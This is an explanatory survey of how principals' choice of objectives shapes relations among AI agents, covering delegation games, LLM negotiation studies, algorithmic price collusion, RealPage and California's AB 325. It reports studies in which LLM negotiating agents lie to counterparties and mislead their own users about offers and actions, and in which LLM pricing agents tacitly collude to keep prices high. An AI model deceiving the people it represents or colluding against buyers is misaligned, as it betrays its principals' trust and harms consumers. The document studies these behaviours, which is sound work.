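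Newer models were not reliably better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving all agents the same written principles for coordination solved the problem in this game, because they then consistently chose the safe 5 points. Developers who want their agents to work with unfamiliar agents may need to agree on common principles as well as rewards.

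Hayler and colleagues' agents had not trained together as a team, so the experiment doesn't show whether team training makes such failures more or less common. Zarov and colleagues' tests also provide little evidence about how Avalon behaves with outsiders. Even the agents that urged others to join the cyberattack ran on versions of Avalon, and the closest test against rivals was a game between two teams. That game measured how agents divided points, but a rival could also exploit habits that help a team. Avalon's agents trained where every teammate could read their full record and sharing information freely could only help the team. An agent that kept this habit while negotiating for a buyer might tell the seller the highest price the buyer would pay.

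## How principals' choice of objectives changes the relation between their agents

A developer who controls a whole team can give all its agents a shared reward. When agents have separate principals, each principal chooses an objective for its own agent, and that choice can change how the other agents behave. Economists call this strategic delegation. They have studied it since the 1980s, mostly with company owners as principals and managers as agents. They have found that an owner can sometimes earn more by giving a manager a goal other than profit.

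*Delegation and the theory of the firm* (Vickers, 1985) gives the example of a monopolist, firm B, whose market firm A may enter. If A enters, B earns more by accommodating it than by fighting. A can predict this, so it enters. Now suppose B's owner appoints a manager who is known to fight every newcomer, whatever the cost. Entry is then unprofitable for A, so it stays out and B keeps its monopoly. B's owner earns more than with a manager who cares only about profit.

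### Two owners who can reward sales

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied what happens when competing owners each choose their managers' incentives. For example, suppose two firms sell the same product, and the margin on each unit (its price minus its cost) is 30 minus the firms' total output. Each firm has an agent that decides how much to produce.

If both owners tell their agents to maximise profit, each agent produces 10 units. The margin is then 30 − 20 = 10, and each firm earns 100. Neither agent can increase its firm's profit by changing only its own output, because a firm that produces *q* units while the other produces 10 earns *q*(20 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 10.

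Now suppose each owner can also reward its agent for sales, so that the agent maximises profit plus a bonus of *b* per unit sold. With an AI agent, the bonus can be just a number in its objective, so it need not cost the owner anything. If the two bonuses are *b*₁ and *b*₂, the first agent produces (30 + 2*b*₁ − *b*₂)/3 units and the second produces (30 + 2*b*₂ − *b*₁)/3. The table shows the owners' profits when each chooses between no bonus and a bonus of 6, with owner 1's profit first.

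| | Owner 2 gives no bonus | Owner 2 gives a bonus of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 gives no bonus | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| Owner 1 gives a bonus of 6 | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

If only owner 1 gives the bonus, its agent produces 14 units. The other agent then cuts its output from 10 to 8 because the extra supply makes each unit less profitable. Owner 1 gains from this cut. But owner 2 has the same incentive, and when both give the bonus, neither agent cuts its output. Each produces 12 units at a margin of 6, and each owner earns 72, compared with 100 if neither gives the bonus, although their customers pay less.

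The owners are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma of their own, which remains even if other bonuses are allowed. If owner 2 sets a bonus of 6 and owner 1 sets a bonus of *b*, owner 1's profit is 2(12 + *b*)(24 − *b*)/9, which is highest when *b* is also 6. Fershtman and Judd found that owners distort their agents' incentives less when they are uncertain about costs beforehand, and more when the firms' costs tend to rise and fall together.

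Owners could also set their agents' degree of common interest directly, by choosing how much weight each agent gives to the other firm's profit. If both weights were 1, the agents would maximise the firms' joint profit, and each owner could earn 112.5. But each owner would then do better by lowering its own agent's weight. In equilibrium, both owners choose a weight of −1/3 and earn about 84 each. At that weight, an agent will give up a dollar of its own firm's profit if doing so costs the other firm more than three dollars. Both owners would be better off if both agents were less hostile, but neither gains by making only its own agent less hostile.

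### Competition in prices

The result can reverse when agents choose prices. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products, and each firm's unit sales equal 33 minus twice its own margin plus the other firm's margin. If the agents maximise profit, they choose a margin of 11, and each firm sells 22 units and earns a profit of 242. If the owners can change how their agents are rewarded for sales, each owner will subtract 1.5 from its agent's reward for every unit sold. The agents then choose a margin of 12, and each firm sells 21 units and earns a profit of 252.

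When an agent commits to producing more, its competitor does better by producing less. But when an agent commits to a low price, its competitor does better by cutting its own price too, which hurts the first firm. Owners of firms that compete on price therefore want agents that are reluctant to cut prices. According to *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987), delegation moves firms that choose quantities closer to perfect competition and firms that choose prices closer to collusion.

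A principal gains from making an AI agent aggressive if others give way to the agent, as in the game of Chicken, but can lose if they retaliate.

### What the other side has to observe

In the quantity example, an owner gains from the bonus only if the other firm's agent knows about it. Suppose owner 1 gives a bonus of 6 in secret. The other agent still expects owner 1's agent to produce 10 units, so it also produces 10. Owner 1's agent produces 13, the margin falls to 7, and owner 1 earns 91 instead of the 100 it would have earned without the bonus.

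The bonus also has to stay in place. If owner 1 announces a bonus of 6, the other agent produces 8 units. Owner 1 could then secretly tell its agent to maximise profit instead. The agent would produce 11 units at a margin of 11, and owner 1 would earn 121 instead of 112. A competitor who foresees this has no reason to believe the announcement.

*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) examines when contracts that outsiders cannot see can still work as commitments. Such contracts cannot do so if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most cases. Terms that a principal includes only to motivate an agent or share risk can then commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a competitor who never sees a salesperson's contract may still know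 that firms in the industry have to pay commission, and so expect the salesperson to push for sales.

Users of AI agents can rewrite a prompt in seconds, so showing someone the prompt is weak evidence of what the agent will do later. Habits from training are harder for a user to change, so a principal who wants others to expect tough bargaining may do better to choose a model known for it.

### Measuring control and cooperation separately

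*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) measures problems of control, between an agent and its principal, separately from problems of cooperation among the agents. Within each kind, it distinguishes problems caused by wrong or conflicting goals from those caused by a lack of ability. The model contains two games with the same possible actions, one with the payoffs that the agents pursue and the other with the payoffs that their principals receive.

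In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the motorway, worth 6 points to a car, and a seafront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, each loses points to congestion, 3 on the motorway or 2 on the seafront. The motorway is each car's best choice whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 points each. If they took different roads, one would get 6 and the other 2, an average of 4. A passenger may prefer the view from the seafront, in which case the car is also pursuing the wrong objective.

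Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- Individual capability is the share of its attainable payoff that an agent achieves, given what the others do. If the other car takes the motorway, a car can get between 2 and 3 points, so one that averages 2.75 has a capability of 0.75.
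- Collective alignment compares each agent's preferences with those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the total. It is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences.
- Collective capability is how far the agents get from their worst equilibrium towards their best possible average payoff. If the two cars find a way to average 3.5 points instead of 3, their collective capability is one half.

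To compare preferences, Sourbut and colleagues put all payoffs on a common scale. In their experiments, they subtract a player's average payoff from each of that player's payoffs, then divide by the overall size of the resulting differences. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the agent's rescaled payoffs and the principal's.

Applying these formulas to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 shows what happens when developers make agents care about each other's principals.

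| What each agent maximises | Alignment with its principal | Alignment between the agents | Each principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own principal's payoff | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 60% its own principal's payoff, 40% the other's | 0.65 | 0.49 | 2 |
| The sum of both payoffs | 0.42 | 1.00 | 2 |

If both principals switch to agents that are less aligned with them, both do better. An agent's alignment with its principal is therefore not enough to judge whether the principal has chosen a good agent.

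Sourbut and colleagues' main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below its maximum. In the simplest case, all the agents' payoffs are on the same scale as their principals'. The shortfall is then at most

M + (*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) + (1 − CC)(*w*\* − *w*₀).

M is a penalty for misalignment, which is zero if every agent has its principal's preferences. *w*\* is the agents' best possible average payoff, *w*₀ is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium if they make no mistakes, and *w*ₑ is their worst average payoff given the mistakes they actually make. CC is their collective capability. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, M and CC are zero and the agents make no mistakes, so the formula gives 2 − 1 = 1, which is what the principals lose when both agents defect.

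The principals lose nothing when their agents maximise the sum, even though M alone is larger than any loss the game could produce. The theorem gives a worst case, and misalignment that helps agents cooperate can be harmless or even useful.

A second bound concerns conflict that no agent can remove. In the car example, the best average is 4, but it would be 6 if both cars could have their favourite outcome at once. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the largest possible gap between these two values shrinks as the players' collective alignment rises. But they also construct games in which collective alignment approaches 1 and each agent serves its principal perfectly, yet the only equilibrium is almost as bad as possible. Conitzer and Oesterheld's two service agents, which undercut each other down to a quality of 0, have the same problem.

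Even perfectly aligned and capable agents may fail to maximise their principals' total payoff if the agents' own payoffs are on different scales. Suppose one plan is worth 2 points to Ann and nothing to Ben, and another is worth 3 to Ben and nothing to Ann. If Ann's agent counts every point double, the two agents will choose Ann's plan, because it gives them a combined payoff of 4 instead of 3. Each agent ranks the plans as its principal does, but together they give Ann's gains too much weight relative to Ben's.

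In experiments on randomly generated games, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time and held the other three at 0.9. Raising any measure increased the principals' average payoff. Alignment mattered more than capability in games with about ten outcomes, where coordination is fairly easy. The bounds became less precise in larger games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from limited data than capability, because measuring capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved.

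These games were abstract payoff tables with the agents' objectives fixed in each. Sourbut and colleagues do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents. These responses matter because, in the duopoly, they lead both owners to choose agents that leave them worse off.

### Serving the operator or serving society

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, but it also makes politics more polarised. The system has failed at direct alignment if Mark didn't want this, but only at social alignment if Mark finds out and doesn't mind.

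The distinction also depends on how large a group one considers. When two companies have competing AI systems, each company harms the other by taking its customers. Each system may still serve its own company's workers and shareholders, and society may approve of the competition because it benefits consumers. An agent can therefore be socially aligned while it works against another agent.

If every agent in the duopoly cared about its competitor's profit, the resulting higher prices would harm customers, so this would not be a step towards social alignment. Korinek and Balwit's standard also requires counting the effects on customers. They don't expect operators to meet it unprompted, and argue for a mixture of social norms, laws, market incentives and technical design.

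### When it pays to mislead your own agent

Principals usually tell an agent what they want and leave it to work out how. They may gain by misstating what they want, even to an agent that works only for them. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) analyses when this happens.

Suppose an item is worth $200 to a buyer, whose agent bids whatever value the buyer reports. One competitor is equally likely to bid any amount from $0 to $300. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a buyer who reports honestly pays $200 if it wins and gains nothing. By reporting a value of $100, the buyer wins a third of the time and gains $100 with each win, for an average gain of about $33 per auction.

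In a second-price auction, the winner pays the next-highest bid, and a buyer using the same agent does best by telling it the true value. Reporting a lower value would not reduce the price, but it could make the buyer lose an auction they would have been glad to win. Honesty would also be best in the first-price auction if the agent understood the rules and bid $100 when told the true value of $200.

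Dube's theorem covers all such cases. The most a principal can gain by lying is the difference between what the agent achieves after an honest report and the best it would achieve after any report. Honesty is optimal exactly when this difference is zero, in which case Dube calls the agent loyal over the actions the principal can steer it towards. An agent can pass this test and still be useless. If it bids $10 whatever the principal reports, the principal gains nothing from either lying or telling the truth.

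Rules that restrict an agent can give its principal a reason to lie. Suppose a cautious platform cuts an agent's bid to 40% of the value the buyer reports, when the best bid is 50% of the true value. The buyer can undo the rule by exaggerating the value by a quarter. Dube proved that when there is one best action, honesty cannot be optimal under a limit that moves an honest principal's agent away from that action but leaves the action available through some other report.

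Dube tested this with 25 language models from five providers. The models bid for a client in a first-price auction, and the experiment then reduced any part of a bid above $40 by 60%. If the client's true value was $200, a model would sensibly bid $100, which this reduction cut to $64. If the client instead reported a value of about $380, the model bid about $190, which was cut to the ideal $100. Clients gained from exaggerating with every model. Seventeen of the models bid identically, and their clients did best when they exaggerated by an average factor of 1.76.

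Dube imposed the limit from outside, so the experiment does not show that the models' own safety training has this effect. It does suggest that the agent should know the limit and look for the best permitted action, because its principal then has no reason to lie. A filter that changes the agent's choice afterwards gives the principal a reason to look for a description that gets round it.

In the duopoly, an owner can gain by asking its agent for sales, even if the agent is loyal and would maximise profit perfectly if told to, because the competitor's agent responds to the objective it observes. This reason to misstate one's interests does not arise in Dube's theorem, which holds the other agents' behaviour fixed.

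### Telling language models how to bargain

A principal can give a language model a new objective in a sentence. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) tested whether GPT models could follow instructions to be altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish in economic games. A principal also needs to know whether such an instruction changes the outcome.

Anthropic's Project Deal offers some evidence from trades in real goods. Some employees asked their agents to be friendly, while one wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or how much a buyer paid. Sellers who gave such instructions did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the asking prices they had given in their interviews, which were about $26 higher on average. The difference that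 remained after accounting for those prices was not significant.

The agents did act on their instructions. One employee asked for the style of "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent kept it up throughout. The instruction changed how the agent talked, but its goal came from the asking price.

The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and in two of them each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on a median price of $12. But the employees rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, so a principal may not notice that the other side has a better agent. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

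*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also found that, in simulated bargaining over supply contracts, more capable models realised more of the available gains from trade and more reliably avoided contracts that were worse for them than no deal. A more capable agent can therefore help both sides as well as win its principal a larger share.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) helps explain why asking prices mattered so much in Project Deal. The researchers gave some agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood this information and used it in their reasoning, but it did not reliably get them better deals. They often offered what the other side valued without asking for something valuable to themselves in return, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. Making the agents state what they wanted for each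 concession did not make the agreements more efficient.

### Bargaining with the principal in the room

The employees in Project Deal could not intervene once trading began. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested what changes when a principal stays involved. The study ran 11,200 negotiations with eight language models in seven games, including selling a bicycle, dividing $100 and sharing out camping supplies.

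In the control condition, each agent received a written description of its user's preferences. In the main test, one of the agents instead worked with a user played by another language model, who gave initial guidance, answered the agent's questions and had to approve the final deal. The two agents in a negotiation always ran on the same model, and the user's actual preferences were the same in both conditions.

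The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. Its agent usually opened with a more demanding offer and made smaller concessions. The gains were largest when the sides negotiated a price (36%) and when they divided $100 (26%). In two games where both sides could gain by trading items they valued differently, having a user made no significant difference. This suggests that users mainly helped their agents claim a larger share and did little to help them find better deals for both sides.

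Having a user also made agents less honest. They presented a flexible wish as a fixed condition in 17% of negotiations with a user, compared with 3% without one. In one case, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Pan and colleagues separately counted other misconduct towards the opposing side, such as false statements about earlier offers or invented time pressure. This occurred in 5.5% of negotiations with a user, compared with 2.6% without one.

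Agents also misled the people they represented. In 14.3% of negotiations with a user, an agent misreported an offer, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or pressured its user with false urgency. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of this misconduct had a measurable effect on what the agents earned.

Having a user who only ever told the agent to decide for itself did not raise earnings, yet agents still misled that user in 8.6% of negotiations. A user who gave guidance at the start and then the same passive replies produced about half of the full gain. The instructions therefore seem to account for the better deals, while much of the misconduct came from simply having someone to report to. The users were simulated, and Pan and colleagues do not know why the agents behaved this way. But their results give reason not to assume that an agent that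 bargains harder for its principal is also more honest with that principal.

### Who can change the game between principals

If principals choose their agents' objectives, and that choice is itself a social dilemma, the principals' interests must change before the agents' interests can. Whoever changes the principals' interests would also have interests of their own.

Principals can sometimes solve the problem themselves. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when players give their agents contracts that everyone can see, any outcome that cannot be improved for one player without harming another can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Owners can do much better this way than with the sales bonuses, because the contracts can do more than add a fixed bonus.

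In the prisoner's dilemma, each principal could tell its agent to cooperate if the other agent has the same instruction, and otherwise to defect. If both do so, both get 2, and a principal who switches to any other instruction faces a defector and gets at most 1. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* describes this as a widespread intuition about players who can see each other's strategies, including players who send delegates. Because the agents compare instructions, they don't each have to wait to see whether the other will cooperate. But each principal still has to be sure that the instruction it sees is the one the other agent will follow. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* makes this condition explicit when it describes an agent as a commitment device whose instruction has to be irreversible.

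Contracts can still be valuable when there is some freedom to revise them. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* considers two firms that choose quantities and whose owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts before these become public. The owners can then coordinate on outcomes at least as profitable as the one they would reach without renegotiation, up to the highest possible joint profit. In the duopoly above, this could raise each owner's profit from 72 to 112.5, with customers paying higher prices.

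Principals who cannot reach such an agreement may need someone with power over both sides, such as the developer of the agents. Claude's constitution does not list the other party in a negotiation among Claude's principals. But when both sides use Claude, as in Project Deal, the same developer has shaped both agents and could make each give some weight to the other side's payoff. No user would then be at a disadvantage against another Claude user, although each could still gain by switching to a developer whose agents gave the other side's payoff no weight.

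The operator of a marketplace could impose a rule on agents from every developer. Its interests may also differ from its users', for example if it earns a percentage of each sale and so benefits from higher prices. Even a rule that looks harmless for each agent separately can make all of them worse off. Dube's example is a stag hunt in which two agents get 4 each if both hunt the stag, while an agent that hunts a hare always gets 3. The best reply to an agent that hunts a hare is to hunt a hare too, so a rule against hunting stags looks harmless, but it removes the equilibrium in which both get 4.

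A legislature can make rules that developers, marketplaces and principals cannot simply undo, and in a democracy the people affected can vote it out. Legislators are not neutral designers either, and they still have to decide whose interests a rule should serve. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method except dictatorship can always combine individual preferences into a consistent ranking for society. They would therefore hold AI systems only to the choices on which people broadly agree, such as saving lives, and leave the remaining conflicts to political institutions.

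## Pricing algorithms and laws that keep sellers' interests apart

Competition law is meant to stop sellers from acting on their common interest in high prices. It works best when sellers have made an agreement, but pricing software can sometimes keep prices high without one.

### What buyers lose when sellers cooperate

In the duopoly where the margin on each unit is 30 minus total output, each firm's agent produces 10 units if both agents maximise only their own firm's profit. If each agent instead gives both firms' profits equal weight, each produces 7.5 units, which raises the margin from 10 to 15 and joint profit from 200 to 225.

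Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay. When the firms sell 20 units, this difference falls steadily from 20 on the first unit to zero on the last, so the total surplus is 20 × 20/2 = 200. When they sell 15 units, the total is 15 × 15/2 = 112.5. The table gives the results for several weights.

| Weight on the other firm's profit | Output per firm | Joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
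|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/3 | 11.25 | 168.8 | 253.1 | 421.9 |
| 0 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 1/2 | 8.57 | 220.4 | 146.9 | 367.3 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 225 | 112.5 | 337.5 |

When the weight rises from 0 to 1, buyers lose 87.5 and the firms gain only 25. Buyers pay 5 more for each of the 15 units they still buy, which transfers 75 to the firms. The firms also stop selling 5 units that buyers valued above cost, so buyers lose another 12.5 and the firms lose 50.

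The last row has the highest social welfare when only the two agents are counted, but it is the worst row for buyers and for everyone overall. The public does best in the first row, with the hostile agents that left both owners worse off.

Common interest between sellers does not always harm buyers. Suppose buyers need one unit from each of two firms, like a razor and its blade, and the number of pairs they buy is 30 minus the sum of the two margins. Agents that maximise their own firms' profits each set a margin of 10, and buyers buy 10 pairs. If each agent weighs the other firm's profit equally with its own, the sum of the margins falls from 20 to 15, and buyers buy 15 pairs. Joint profit again rises from 200 to 225, but this time buyers' surplus also rises, from 50 to 112.5. The firms' profits are the same in both examples, so a designer who looked only at the agents could not tell which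 kind of cooperation harms buyers.

### Avoiding price wars and pooling profits

Sellers that make the same product can keep prices high without any change in their interests. If each firm in the duopoly produces 7.5 units a day, each earns 112.5. A firm that cheats does best by producing 11.25 units, which earns it about 127 that day. If the other firm responds by going back to 10 units for good, both then earn 100 a day. Cheating is therefore unprofitable if each firm values tomorrow's profit at at least 53% of today's, though each would still gain by cheating if the other never noticed. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers have not agreed to it.

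Sellers can also change their interests by pooling their profits. If the two firms split the pool equally, a firm that raises its output to 11.25 lowers the joint profit from 225 to about 211. Its own half falls from 112.5 to about 105, so it has no reason to cheat, even in secret.

A shared pricing tool can have a similar effect if its vendor designs it to raise prices for all its clients, because a single objective then influences several sellers' prices. Sharing data can make tacit collusion easier by helping each seller notice when another cuts its price, and it can supply a shared tool with the information it needs. It does not by itself change what a seller gains from undercutting the others.

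### Language models that avoid price wars

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that software could learn to collude in a simulated market. Their sellers used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much each action will earn in the long run. The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price, and they punished a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raising them again over several periods. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) explain that many people doubted this would happen in practice, because such algorithms need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them.

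Fish and colleagues put language models, which are already trained, in the same kind of market. Two agents built on GPT-4 each set a price in each of 300 periods. Each agent could see both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit, but didn't suggest cooperating or reveal that its competitor was also a computer program.

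The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, while the other stated that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, defined here as the single-period Nash equilibrium. Agents given the first version set substantially higher prices than those given the second, and earned profits close to those of a monopolist that owned both firms. A seller could easily write the first prompt without thinking of collusion.

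Agents with the first prompt also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is stronger evidence of an effect than the agents' explanations. The main results also held in 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

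### When high prices break down

Real sellers differ in their goals, data and software, which can make collusion harder. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* with agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
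|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its competitor's past prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Patience made a large difference, as the theory of repeated play predicts, and a principal can change it with one line of a prompt. Some differences between agents did not help buyers. When a smaller model competed with a larger one, it followed the larger model's pricing. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning seller, however, prevented lasting collusion, apparently because the two could not interpret each other's price signals.

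Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market with identical products, where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Most standard learning algorithms eventually brought prices close to cost. Two language model agents kept prices high when they saw the full price history and chose a new price every period. Prices fell towards the competitive level when the agents saw only a summary of past results and set probabilities for many possible prices, which a program then used to set prices for the next 25 or 50 periods.

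In some mixed markets, one agent eventually set a high price while the other repeatedly charged a little less, and both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an authority that inspects only the model and the prompt could miss what keeps prices high. It would also need to know what data the agent sees, how often it acts, and what kind of agents it competes with.

Agents can also avoid competition by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market between them.

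### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adopting the software increased margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins increased only if all of them adopted it.

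The researchers had prices for every station in the country but did not know which stations used the software. They inferred this from three measures, described in an earlier version of the study by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021): how often a station changed its price each day, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a competitor. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted abruptly within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

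Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a well-managed station might be more likely both to buy the software and to raise its margins. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as an indirect measure of whether the brand's headquarters encouraged adoption. This let them estimate the effect of adoption that resulted from that encouragement, provided the encouragement didn't affect a station's margins in some other way.

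In the 2021 version, adoption raised margins by about 9% on average. In areas with two stations, margins rose by about 38% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. The 2020 version, by Assad and colleagues, estimated the increase when both adopted at 28%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Average margins at monopoly stations did not change significantly. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, it should have raised them at these stations too.

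Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, which fits the idea that the algorithms were learning. The stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, which makes undercutting less profitable. But the researchers had no direct evidence that any company had behaved anticompetitively. They also could not tell from price data whether two stations had bought software from the same supplier, so the study does not separate tacit collusion from the effects of a shared tool.

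German law may have made it easier for petrol stations to watch one another's prices. Since 2013, stations have had to report price changes in real time so that drivers can find cheap fuel. The authorities introduced the rule partly because they worried about tacit collusion, but a competitor's software can use the same information to respond quickly to a price cut.

### What competition law forbids

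American competition law focuses on agreements. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, the federal Sherman Act and California's Cartwright Act both prohibit agreements that restrain trade, including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They would also prohibit competing sellers from pooling their profits to keep prices high or paying one another to sell less. Competing sellers therefore mostly can't use the contracts and side payments that help agents escape other social dilemmas.

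Competitors can break the law without communicating directly. In a "hub-and-spoke" cartel, each seller deals with the same intermediary, which coordinates them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses how a software supplier could be the hub and its customers the spokes.

The law is harder to apply to agents that learn to avoid price wars on their own, because their owners may never have agreed to anything. Fish and colleagues imagine an honest merchant who asks a language model whether it would collude. GPT-4's answer was no, but agents built on it kept prices high in the researchers' experiments. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning gives companies a reason to find out how their software sets prices, but prosecutors in such a case would still need evidence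 of an agreement.

### The RealPage case

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The federal government sued it in August 2024 and later added six property management companies to the case. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out two main claims about agreements. Competing landlords allegedly agreed to share confidential data through RealPage, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. They also allegedly agreed to use software that RealPage had designed to align their prices.

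The department alleged that the software contained rules called "guardrails", which overrode its normal calculations in ways that tended to raise rents. If so, besides sharing information, the landlords had a common supplier whose design choice moved their prices towards their joint interest.

The settlement of November 2025 restricts both the data and the design:

- When recommending a rent, RealPage generally cannot use confidential data from competing properties.
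- It can train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any landlord who accepts recommendations automatically must set the conditions individually.
- Limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must choose its own.
- RealPage cannot help landlords discuss pricing strategies with one another, and an independent monitor will check its compliance for three years.

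Under the settlement, competing landlords can still use the same software, but each landlord's price is meant to depend on that landlord's own data and decisions.

A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as reported in MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). Some states still want to pursue RealPage and told the court that the federal settlement does not resolve their own cases, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

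Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026, a Tennessee court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settling defendants denied wrongdoing, according to the official website for the renters' claims, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settlements did not require a court to decide whether the software had raised rents illegally.

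### California's AB 325

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, restricts the use and distribution of common pricing algorithms in every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing someone else into adopting its recommended price. The state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight (2025) quotes these provisions in a letter to companies in the petrol market.

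The definition covers "competitor data" without limiting it to confidential data, so a general-purpose language model might qualify if two sellers gave it their competitors' public prices. But using such a model would not by itself break the law, since both prohibitions also require either a conspiracy or coercion.

AB 325 also makes it easier to begin a lawsuit under the Cartwright Act. A complaint must describe facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but it need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the sellers. This matters for algorithmic pricing because prices can look the same whether or not sellers conspired, and the best evidence may be in software that the customers suing them cannot see.

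### Arguments over the rules

An analysis for the California Assembly argued that algorithms can fix prices more efficiently and on a larger scale than people can, and that this price fixing is harder to detect and prove. The bill it examined, which was broader than the final law, would have prohibited distributing a common pricing algorithm with the intent that two or more sellers use it to set or recommend prices for similar products.

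The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) warned that even the narrower law creates legal uncertainty for companies that distribute or use pricing tools, because of its rule on coercion. For example, it could be unclear whether a supplier coerces its customers by making its recommendations inconvenient to reject. According to the Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763*, the ban on conspiracies covers the same conduct as before, and the real change is the lower standard for complaints. Easier lawsuits could expose more collusion, but they could also make honest sellers pay to defend themselves.

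Pricing software can also help customers. The 2021 version of the German petrol study found that monopoly stations lowered the prices at the top of their range after adopting it. RealPage maintains that its data have pushed rents down, and one of its representatives said the settlement would "bless" the legality of its products, according to The Real Deal (2025). A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* (2025) called the settlement a "green light" for algorithmic price-fixing. Fortune (2025) reported that the federal settlement required no damages and no admission of wrongdoing, so its deterrent effect depends largely on the restrictions and the monitor.

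Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the government's theory that sharing information helps sellers coordinate. The support is indirect because their experiment gave one seller less information than the other about its competitor's past prices, while the RealPage settlement restricts confidential data for all the company's clients. Landlords can also still see the rents that others advertise.

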